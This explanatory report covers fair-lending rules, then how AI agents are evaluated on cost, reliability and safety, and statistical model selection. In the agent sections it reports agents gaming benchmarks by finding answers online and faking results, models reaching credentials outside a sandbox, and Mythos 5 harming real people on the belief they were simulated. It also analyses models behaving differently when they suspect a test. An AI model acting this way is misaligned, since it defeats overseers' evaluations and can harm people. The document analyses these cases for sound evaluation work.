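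In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21, is one of the rules that carry out the order. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule expressly states that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability, and the agency had already stopped using the concept in supervision and enforcement. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB had never taken this position before and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

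Lenders can't yet treat the question as settled, because two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes one in the District of Columbia. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other on October 29, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the law.

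ECOA still prohibits intentional discrimination, including through variables that stand in for race or sex. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact, because they can still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans but not most personal loans, so state law matters more to a lender like Upstart. Laufer and colleagues cite New Jersey's January 2025 guidance on algorithmic discrimination as one of the official statements that tell companies to search for less discriminatory alternatives.

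### Whether lenders should have to search

The strongest reason to require lenders to search for less discriminatory models is that some rejections are avoidable. If two models serve the lender equally well, using the more discriminatory one denies some people loans without benefiting the lender. The lender is also much better placed to search, since it already has the data and software, which a rejected applicant would have to sue to obtain. Without a requirement, a lender that updates its models only to improve accuracy has little reason to search.

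Supporters also point to continuing disparities. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) cites evidence that mortgage lenders rejected applicants of colour more often than white applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size. This shows that disparities persist, but not that a better model was available in each case.

Opponents argue first that Congress never imposed the duty. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) contends that regulators had stretched ECOA beyond its clear language and relied on theories that didn't demonstrate causation. This argument concerns who may require a search and doesn't address whether a search is worthwhile.

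A more practical objection is that nobody has defined how much accuracy a lender must give up. Upstart and its monitor couldn't agree on a limit after three years of cooperation, and neither courts nor agencies had set one. A lender could spend heavily on a search and still face a lawsuit over a model it rejected. Critics can also object that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups takes race into account, even though the model never uses an applicant's race.

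These objections are more persuasive against requiring lenders to reach a particular approval ratio than against requiring them to search for fairer models and keep records. A lender could meet the second requirement by deciding in advance how much accuracy it would give up, recording the models it tested and explaining its choice. A regulator could then check whether the lender had rejected a fairer model over a loss of accuracy that it accepts in its ordinary updates.

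## Comparing AI agents on cost, reliability and safety

Two AI agents can complete the same share of tasks while one costs nine times as much or does far more damage when it fails. An agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, a program that lets the model act, for example by browsing websites, running code or changing a database. The scaffold contains the prompts, tools and control logic, so an agent's score measures the model and scaffold together.

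### Nine models, nine benchmarks and several scaffolds

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a Princeton-led project that varies models, scaffolds and benchmarks in one design. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had been used to test four or more of these models with the same scaffold.

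The choice of scaffold had large effects on the results. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, GPT-5 cost $171 with the SeeAct scaffold, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with BrowserUse, and their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so a leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company's models.

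The team also built a general-purpose scaffold and compared it with specialised ones on two benchmarks. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons. Buyers who plan to use a model with their own software should therefore test that combination.

### Plotting accuracy against cost

For each benchmark, the leaderboard plots accuracy against cost and draws a line, the Pareto frontier, through the agents that give the best accuracy for the money. The line accounts for the option of splitting tasks between agents. Suppose agent A solves 20% of tasks at $1 per task, B solves 60% at $9, and C solves 35% at $5. Neither A nor B is both cheaper and more accurate than C, but randomly sending half the tasks to A and half to B would solve 40% at an average of $5, so C falls below the frontier. This method suits a company with thousands of similar tasks. Someone with a single task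 has to pick one agent and might still choose C.

On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model, was on the frontier for seven of the nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, was on it for only one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on. The team skipped the ninth because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

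When Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against tokens instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three benchmarks. Prices can change quickly (the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release), so a dashboard should store token counts and recalculate costs from current prices.

### When more reasoning didn't help

The team ran four models at lower and higher reasoning effort. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract's claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs is stronger than this result, because the 21 include ties.

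The finding is also compatible with effort making no difference. If higher effort were equally likely to raise or lower a score, about 18 of 36 comparisons would come out lower by chance, with a standard deviation of 3. Some of the benchmarks are also small. The customer service test has only 50 tasks, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 7 points. The setting labelled "high" gave the Claude models just 4,096 tokens for reasoning. On the newer Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra gained five points between medium and maximum effort. Buyers therefore have good reason to test both settings on their own tasks rather than assume that the cheaper one is as good.

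### What the logs revealed

An agent's log records every step the agent took. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand. From this sample they could estimate how often a flag was right, but not how many cases the search missed.

Some agents passed tests without solving the tasks. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online. Others wrote plausible results directly into their code. The team also found in the logs that a scaffold for the customer service benchmark included real test questions among its worked examples, so they threw out the scaffold's results.

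Failures varied even more, though a web benchmark gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. In the logs, agents did things that would be disastrous in a real product, such as booking a flight with the wrong card. Other failures were weak evidence of the agent's ability. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

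Agents that checked their answers, for example by writing tests for their own code, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that checking caused the success, since some tasks may be both easier to solve and easier to check.

### Five successes in a row

A success rate also doesn't show whether an agent will succeed on the same task tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this by running each task five times. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every run and the runs are independent, the chance of five successes is

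$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59 .$$

Dashboards sometimes report the opposite measure, pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The same agent would score 99.999% on this measure.

Five successes can be much more likely than 59% if the failures are concentrated in a few tasks. To capture this, Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency. If a share $\hat p_t$ of the runs of task $t$ succeed, the agent's consistency on that task is

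$$c_t = 1 - 4\,\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t) ,$$

and its outcome consistency is the average of $c_t$ over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half of the time. These three invented agents all have a success rate of 90%:

| Agent | Five successes out of five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 59% | 0.64 |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, solves the rest half of the time | 81% | 0.80 |
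| Always solves 90% of tasks, never solves the rest | 90% | 1.00 |

A company can learn which tasks not to give the third agent, but the first agent could fail on any task. The table uses the agents' true chances of success. With only five runs per task, the first agent's consistency score would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64, so consistency scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

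The consistency column needs accuracy beside it because an agent that fails every task also has a consistency of 1. Consistency partly depends on accuracy, since an agent with overall accuracy $p$ has a consistency of at least $1-4p(1-p)$. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The objection that capable enough agents will be reliable anyway therefore has some merit, but only for agents that almost never fail.

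The researchers also measure whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money from run to run. Similar steps make an agent easier to audit, though they may be undesirable in creative work.

### Robustness, confidence and the severity of failures

The other measures cover three further properties.

| Property | What the testers do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Reword instructions, make tools fail, or change data formats | Accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before, up to a maximum of 1 |
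| Predictability | Ask the agent, after each task, how confident it is that it succeeded | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules, such as a wrong refund | 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity |

The robustness score is a ratio, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% when somebody rewords the instructions scores 0.90. A ten-point loss therefore lowers a weak agent's score much more than a strong agent's.

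Predictability includes separate scores for calibration and discrimination. Discrimination measures how often a success received higher confidence than a failure. A supervisor deciding which results to check needs good discrimination, and an agent can be well calibrated without it.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe, and treat it as a minimum requirement instead. The safety score could hide one too, because it averages the severity of violations across tasks. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so an agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a severe violation on 1%. A buyer should look at the number of severe violations separately.

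*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two properties, recoverability and governability, for agents that keep memories or act on outside systems. A buyer whose agent can delete records would want to know whether anyone can restore them.

### Whether reliability kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose much less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

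The parts moved differently:

- Calibration improved noticeably, with the Claude models doing especially well.
- Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.
- Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.
- Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded.
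- The newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Some of the lag comes from how the overall score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of it, and two of the three robustness measures had little room to rise because they were already close to their maximum. The Brier score has the opposite effect, since it can improve with accuracy alone. An agent that is right half of the time and always gives 50% confidence scores 0.75 for predictability, while one that is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence scores 0.95, although neither can tell its successes from its failures. The low outcome consistency is more convincing evidence than the overall trend because neither problem affects it.

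The τ-bench results come from only 26 of the benchmark's 50 tasks, because the researchers dropped 24 in which an earlier study had found errors. Dropping them improved predictability and safety for almost every agent, since an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The full 50-task benchmark was part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The researchers also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different one could change the results.

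How much reliability a buyer needs depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews its code, but unacceptable as an unattended customer service agent.

### Equal rates on a safety test

Developers' own safety tests cover more serious behaviour than wrong refunds. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse. In one test, Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how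 often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

The gap between the first two models is too small to matter. Detecting a true difference of 0.2 points between such low rates would take roughly 120,000 independent scenarios per model. The improvement on Mythos 5 is far too large to be noise.

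A single safety column can still mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often of the models tested, and refused malicious requests least often. A security company and a public chatbot service would weigh those two results very differently. Many safety benchmarks also largely track general capability, as the section on HELM described, but a rate that falls from 39% to 3% between models of the same family is harder to explain by capability.

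### How test awareness could distort the comparison

Mythos 5.2 also said that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will be better than its behaviour in use. Let $a$ be the share of scenarios in which it suspects a test, $v$ its violation rate in those scenarios and $u$ its rate in the others. The test measures

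$$r = a\,v + (1-a)\,u .$$

Two models with the same $r$ can have very different values of $u$. In the worst case, suspicion prevents every violation, so $v = 0$ and $u = r/(1-a)$.

How bad this could be depends on how often the models suspect a test, and the available measures of that differ greatly. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from automated audits that looked inside the models for signs of test awareness. These signs were linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. If the same shares applied in the sandbox test, the worst-case rates would be 5.4% and 5.2%, so the two models would still be nearly equal.

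The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a much higher figure. In 96% of cases in the institute's own test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. With that share, the worst-case rate would be 78%.

By the same arithmetic, test awareness could explain all of the improvement since Mythos 5 only if Mythos 5.2 recognised at least 92% of the scenarios as tests. That is implausible on the first measure but possible on the second. The 78% figure is a limit on what the data allow, not an estimate, because neither measure comes from the sandbox test and considering a possibility is much weaker than believing it.

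A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at AISI, Mythos 5 took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. A model that causes harm because it thinks nobody is real will look worse in an obvious simulation than in ordinary use. The researchers nevertheless advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, and the incident supports their advice because the people affected were real.

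Claude isn't the only model with this problem. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests in which Meta's Muse Spark called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and took covert actions anyway.

### Evidence that could separate the two readings

When AISI replayed the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 and more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

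One method is to run the same scenario with different cues about whether it is real, though this works only if the model believes the cues. AISI (2026) told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, and the attack rate didn't fall, so the belief that people were simulated was probably more of an excuse than a cause. The same experiment on Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be more informative than their equal overall rates, because it could show that one model's violations rise when the scenario looks real and the other's don't.

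A second experiment avoids that problem by changing the model's internal state. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes how Anthropic looked for unspoken test awareness inside an earlier Mythos model and studied the effect of suppressing it. Suppression can disturb other parts of a model's thinking, so a fair comparison would also suppress something unrelated. For Mythos 5.2, cheema argues that Anthropic published little or nothing on how much awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

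Comparing the scenarios in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't takes fewer resources but provides weaker evidence, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the most tempting, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

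The most direct evidence comes from real use. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported one group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure isn't comparable to the 3.1%, because ordinary work presents far fewer temptations than a test built around them. A fair comparison would measure violations per opportunity while both models did similar work under the same monitor.

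It would also need a monitor that catches most violations, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A buyer choosing between two agents with equal safety scores can depend less on all of this by giving the agent only the credentials its task requires and keeping logs that the agent can't alter.

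## A worked selection among four candidates

Suppose a company wants a model to answer customers' questions and is considering the four candidates from the first section. Staff will check only the model's low-confidence answers, so the company needs good calibration. It also wants the model to serve two groups of users about equally well.

### Requirements before scores

Before looking at any results, the company requires a calibration error and a fairness gap of at most 0.05 each. Unlike a weighted score, a requirement doesn't let high accuracy make up for a large fairness gap. But it treats gaps of 0.050 and 0.051 differently, although no test of this size could tell them apart.

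The company has to set the limits first because they can determine which model wins. A fairness limit of 0.04 would leave only C, and a limit of 0.06 would allow D.

The table also gives one-sided 95% bounds for the fairness gap, assuming that the 1,000 items split evenly between the two groups.

| Candidate | Calibration error | Fairness gap | Lower bound | Upper bound | Meets both limits as measured |
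|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.055 | 0.125 | no |
| B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.086 | yes |
| C | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.058 | yes |
| D | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.021 | 0.099 | no |

A fails both requirements and D fails on fairness. B's measured gap is exactly at the fairness limit, so it is very uncertain whether B truly meets it. If a model's true gap were 0.07, its measured gap would still be 0.05 or less in nearly one test in five.

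The company could reject a model only when the lower bound is above the limit, in which case only A would fail on fairness. A stricter rule would accept a model only when the upper bound is below the limit, and even C would fail. The lenient rule suits requirements that are merely desirable, and the strict one suits those that protect people.

The company decides to use the measured values for its shortlist and the strict rule for final approval. If C's true gap is 0.02, the company needs about 3,700 items to give C an 80% chance of passing the strict rule. If B's true gap is 0.05, B has a 5% chance of passing, however many items the company uses.

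Noise affects calibration error differently, because it tends to raise a well-calibrated model's error. With ten bins of 100 answers, a perfectly calibrated model with 85% accuracy could easily show an error of nearly 0.03. C's error of 0.03 may therefore be entirely noise.

### B against C on accuracy

B and C remain. Of the 1,000 items, B alone is right on 60 and C alone on 40, so B's accuracy is 0.020 higher. The standard error of this paired difference is $\sqrt{0.0996/1000}$, or 0.010, and the 95% interval runs from just above 0 to 0.040. Whether this counts as a real lead depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer.

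| Question | Result | Answer at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Do B and C differ, using the standard error? | p = 0.045 | Yes |
| Do they differ, using an exact test on the 60–40 split? | p = 0.057 | Not shown |
| Do they differ, as one of six pairs among four candidates? | Fails Holm's correction | Not shown |
| Is B better by more than 0.01? | p = 0.16 | Not shown |
| Is C less than 0.04 worse? | p = 0.02 | Yes |

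The exact test is McNemar's, which uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) presents software that automatically applies the test to paired right-or-wrong answers.

The company doesn't need Holm's correction, because it ruled out A and D on other metrics and planned a single accuracy comparison. It would need the correction if it had looked through all six pairs for an interesting result. In that case, a p-value of 0.045 could pass only if the other five pairs were also significant, and the difference between A and B is not (p = 0.29).

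The company had decided in advance that a difference of 0.01 or less wouldn't matter. B is probably somewhat more accurate than C, but the data don't show that its lead is large enough to matter.

The software by Ackerman and colleagues also reports an effect size, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For B and C it is 0.06, well below the 0.5 that conventionally counts as medium. The effect size is a poor guide to cost because it can change while the accuracy gap stays the same. If B were right on 20 items that C missed, and C were never right where B was wrong, B's accuracy lead would still be 0.020, but the effect size would more than double to 0.14. A company can judge the cost better by pricing 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 customers.

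### How many weightings each model wins

The company next compares B and C on all four metrics. B leads by 0.02 on accuracy but trails by 0.01 on calibration, 0.01 on accuracy under perturbation and 0.03 on fairness. With a weight for each metric, B has the higher total when

$$2w_{\text{acc}} > w_{\text{cal}} + w_{\text{pert}} + 3w_{\text{fair}} .$$

C wins whenever accuracy has less than a third of the weight, and B wins whenever accuracy has more than 60%. Between those thresholds, the winner depends on how much of the remaining weight goes to fairness.

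A company unsure of its weights can calculate the share of all possible weightings that each model wins. If a model leads by $a$ on one metric and trails by $b_k$ on each of the others, its share against that rival is

$$\prod_k \frac{a}{a+b_k} .$$

For B this is $\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{2}{5}$, or 18%. The formula treats every set of weights that adds up to 1 as equally likely.

| Weightings and scores | B wins | C wins |
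|---|---|---|
| All weightings | 18% | 82% |
| Only those that give accuracy at least half the weight | 95% | 5% |
| All, if B's accuracy lead were 0.01 | 6% | 94% |
| All, if B's accuracy lead were 0.03 | 28% | 72% |
| All, if B and C had equal fairness gaps | 44% | 56% |

If the company had set no requirements, A would win only 0.2% of weightings, despite having the highest accuracy, and D would win none.

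Companies don't pick their weights at random, so the 82% is not the probability that C is the better choice. The second row is more relevant to a company that cares mainly about accuracy. The last three rows show that noise matters too, since accuracy leads of 0.01 and 0.03 are each only one standard error from the measured 0.02.

Ackerman and colleagues combine weights with significance testing. They put the metrics on a common scale, average them for each test item and run a paired test on the averages. This works for accuracy, but calibration error and fairness gaps have no value for a single item. The company would have to test such metrics separately and combine the p-values, which can hide that B wins on one metric and C on another.

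The researchers applied the method to 15 code-writing models, using three metrics and four programming languages. Every pair of models differed significantly, even the second and third, whose average scores were 0.578 and 0.577. They did not test how different weights would change these results.

### Naming a winner or keeping a shortlist

Statisticians have studied this kind of choice since the 1950s, first for crops and medical treatments. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, describe the approach that Robert Bechhofer introduced in 1954. The user sets an indifference zone $\delta$, the smallest difference worth detecting, and the method gives the number of items needed to pick the best candidate with a chosen probability:

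$$n = \frac{2h^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one model's score on an item, and $h$ grows with the number of candidates. For four candidates, 95% probability and $\delta = 0.02$, $h$ is 2.06 and each model needs about 2,700 separate items. If all the models answer the same items, the variance of the paired difference, about 0.1, replaces $2\sigma^2$ and the number falls to about 1,060.

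Bechhofer's method always selects a winner, even when the models are equal. This suits a company that has to choose a model and would accept one within 0.02 of the best. The probability applies to repeated uses of the method and doesn't show that this particular winner is better.

Shanti Gupta's subset selection, from 1956, keeps a shortlist instead. The shortlist includes every candidate whose score is within a distance $d$ of the highest, as *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures* (Gupta and Panchapakesan, 1971) explains. The method sets $d$ so that the list contains the true best candidate with at least a chosen probability. If all four candidates are equal, a 95% rule keeps 3.8 of them on average, so a long list is a sign of uninformative data.

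*The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) describes a way to build a shortlist by elimination. The procedure tests whether all the remaining models are equally good. If the test rejects this, the procedure drops the worst model and tests again, stopping when a test finds no difference. With enough data, the surviving set contains the best model or models with at least the chosen probability. In the paper's study of US inflation forecasts, the set was small for a period of volatile inflation, but a later, calmer period gave much less information about which model was best.

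Here are the results on accuracy alone at the 95% level, assuming that every paired difference has a standard error of about 0.010.

| Method | All four candidates | B and C only |
|---|---|---|
| Bechhofer's selection | A | B |
| Gupta's subset | A and B | B |
| Model confidence set | A and B | B, or both with the exact test |

The model confidence set procedure eliminates D first because it trails A by four standard errors. It eliminates C next because it trails A by three. The procedure then stops because A and B are only about one standard error apart.

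None of these methods accounts for calibration or fairness unless the user builds them into the score. With all four candidates, Bechhofer's method picks a model that fails both of the company's requirements, and the two shortlists drop C. The company therefore has to apply its requirements before using these methods.

### Sending more tests to close contenders

Testing every candidate equally wastes money on models that are clearly behind. Sequential methods check the scores as they arrive and stop testing the losers. Hong and colleagues describe one by Edward Paulson that compares candidates in pairs. For B and C, with 95% probability and an indifference zone of 0.02, one version stops after $n$ items if either model leads by at least

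$$15 - 0.01n$$

right answers. If B gains two right answers on C per 100 items, it reaches the required lead of 10 after 500 items, half the length of the full test. The required lead is large early on because scores vary so much in small samples. Checking an ordinary p-value after every item would produce far too many false winners.

Another approach, successive halving, drops the weaker half of the candidates after each round. With a budget of 4,000 answers, the company could give all four models 500 items and then give the best two another 1,000 each. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) also describes LUCB, which keeps testing the current leader and its strongest contender. If the company used either method on accuracy alone, it would probably spend most of its budget on A and B, but it needs to compare B and C.

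Newer methods also choose which items to use. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) presents Select-LLM, which starts with the questions on which the models agree least. Across 23 datasets, Select-LLM found the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labelled answers than the strongest competing method. Because the questions are chosen for disagreement, a model's raw accuracy on them isn't an estimate of its accuracy in use.

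*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) presents a method that makes fewer model calls by predicting the missing cells of a score matrix. These predictions can be biased and make the wrong model look best. The method corrects them with real results, so its confidence intervals remain valid even though earlier scores determine what it tests next.

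### Overfitting through selection

Choosing a model, prompt or setting by its test score makes that score too high, an effect called the winner's curse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured this effect on 13 datasets. They tuned only two settings of a classifier and compared two procedures. In the first, they chose the settings once, using all the data, and then estimated the error rate by cross-validation. In the second, they chose the settings again in each round of cross-validation, without using that round's test data.

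Choosing on all the data gave a lower error rate on every dataset, and significantly lower on 11. On breast cancer data, the error rate was 26.3% when choosing on all the data and 27.5% with the other procedure. That 1.2-point gap was more than five times the difference between the best and worst of three classifiers that Cawley and Talbot compared on the same data.

The company could make the same mistake by trying ten prompts with A and only one with B. If the ten prompts were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the best prompt's score would overstate A's accuracy by about 0.005, which is half of A's lead over B. A fair comparison gives each candidate the same number of attempts and tests the chosen prompts on new items.

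When dhAIBench, the dashboard for linguists described in the first section, summarises results across models, it can select each model's latest run or its most accurate one. Tichý and colleagues warn in a footnote that selecting the most accurate run can overstate the expected performance of models with many runs. If runs of one model vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of ten will be about 0.015 above the model's average, an advantage that a model with a single run doesn't get. The dashboard's default model grouping avoids this by averaging the runs.

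### Reusing a test set

The problem gets worse when people use the scores to decide what to submit next. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on a competition's leaderboard. The attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote, which adds up their small advantages on the hidden answers. With 1,000 questions and 200 random submissions, the combined entry would score roughly 60% on the leaderboard but still 50% on new questions.

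The proposed remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the participant learns very little from small changes. On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies it by ten. The same increase raises the Ladder's worst-case error bound by only about 44%.

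One version of the Ladder uses the standard error of the paired difference as its margin. If B had set the previous best score, A's lead of 0.010 would just exceed the margin of 0.0095. The Ladder limits what participants can learn from the leaderboard, but it doesn't show that each new leader is really better.

Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition on Kaggle. The rankings hardly changed, but there had been little overfitting to correct, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm in ordinary use. The method is weaker if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

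A company's own staff are unlikely to mount such an attack, but a team that adjusts its prompts against the same 1,000 items every month is doing something similar by accident. The team can apply the same rule by replacing its current version only when a new one beats it by at least a margin set in advance.

### Confirmation on fresh data

The company now collects 4,000 new items that resemble its customers' questions, half from each group of users. Nobody has used them to adjust a prompt or choose a model. It tests B and C once, with these invented results:

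| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.855 | 0.843 |
| Calibration error | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Fairness gap | 0.052 | 0.021 |
| 95% upper bound for the fairness gap | 0.070 | 0.040 |

The company chooses C, the only model whose upper bound is below 0.05. C is less accurate than B by 0.012, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.022, so the company expects C to make about 12 more mistakes per 1,000 questions.

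The new test doesn't show that B's true gap is above 0.05 either, but the company had decided beforehand to pass only models shown to meet the requirement. Under the lenient rule, both models would pass, and a company that gave accuracy at least three-quarters of the weight would choose B. On the first test, any weight above 0.6 was enough because B's accuracy lead was larger.

If neither model had passed and the company had adjusted the prompts, it would have needed new items for the next confirmation test, because the original 4,000 would have become part of the selection.

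### What to record about the decision

The record should let another person repeat the choice and see how it could have gone differently. The tool behind dhAIBench saves much of the technical part automatically, including prompts, settings, the model's and provider's names, each prediction and a log of every attempt. The company should keep:

- the requirements, the smallest difference that matters and the rule for final approval, with the date on which it set them;
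- the exact version of each candidate, with its prompt and settings;
- every candidate, prompt and run that it tried, including those it rejected, since the size of the winner's curse depends on that number;
- each model's answer to each item, so that others can recalculate the paired differences;
- the statistical tests it used and the number of comparisons it corrected for;
- the range of weights it considered reasonable, and which model wins within that range;
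- how often it had used each test set before;
- the results on fresh data, and the reason for accepting C's lower accuracy;
- the changes that would require a new test, such as an update to the model or a new group of customers.
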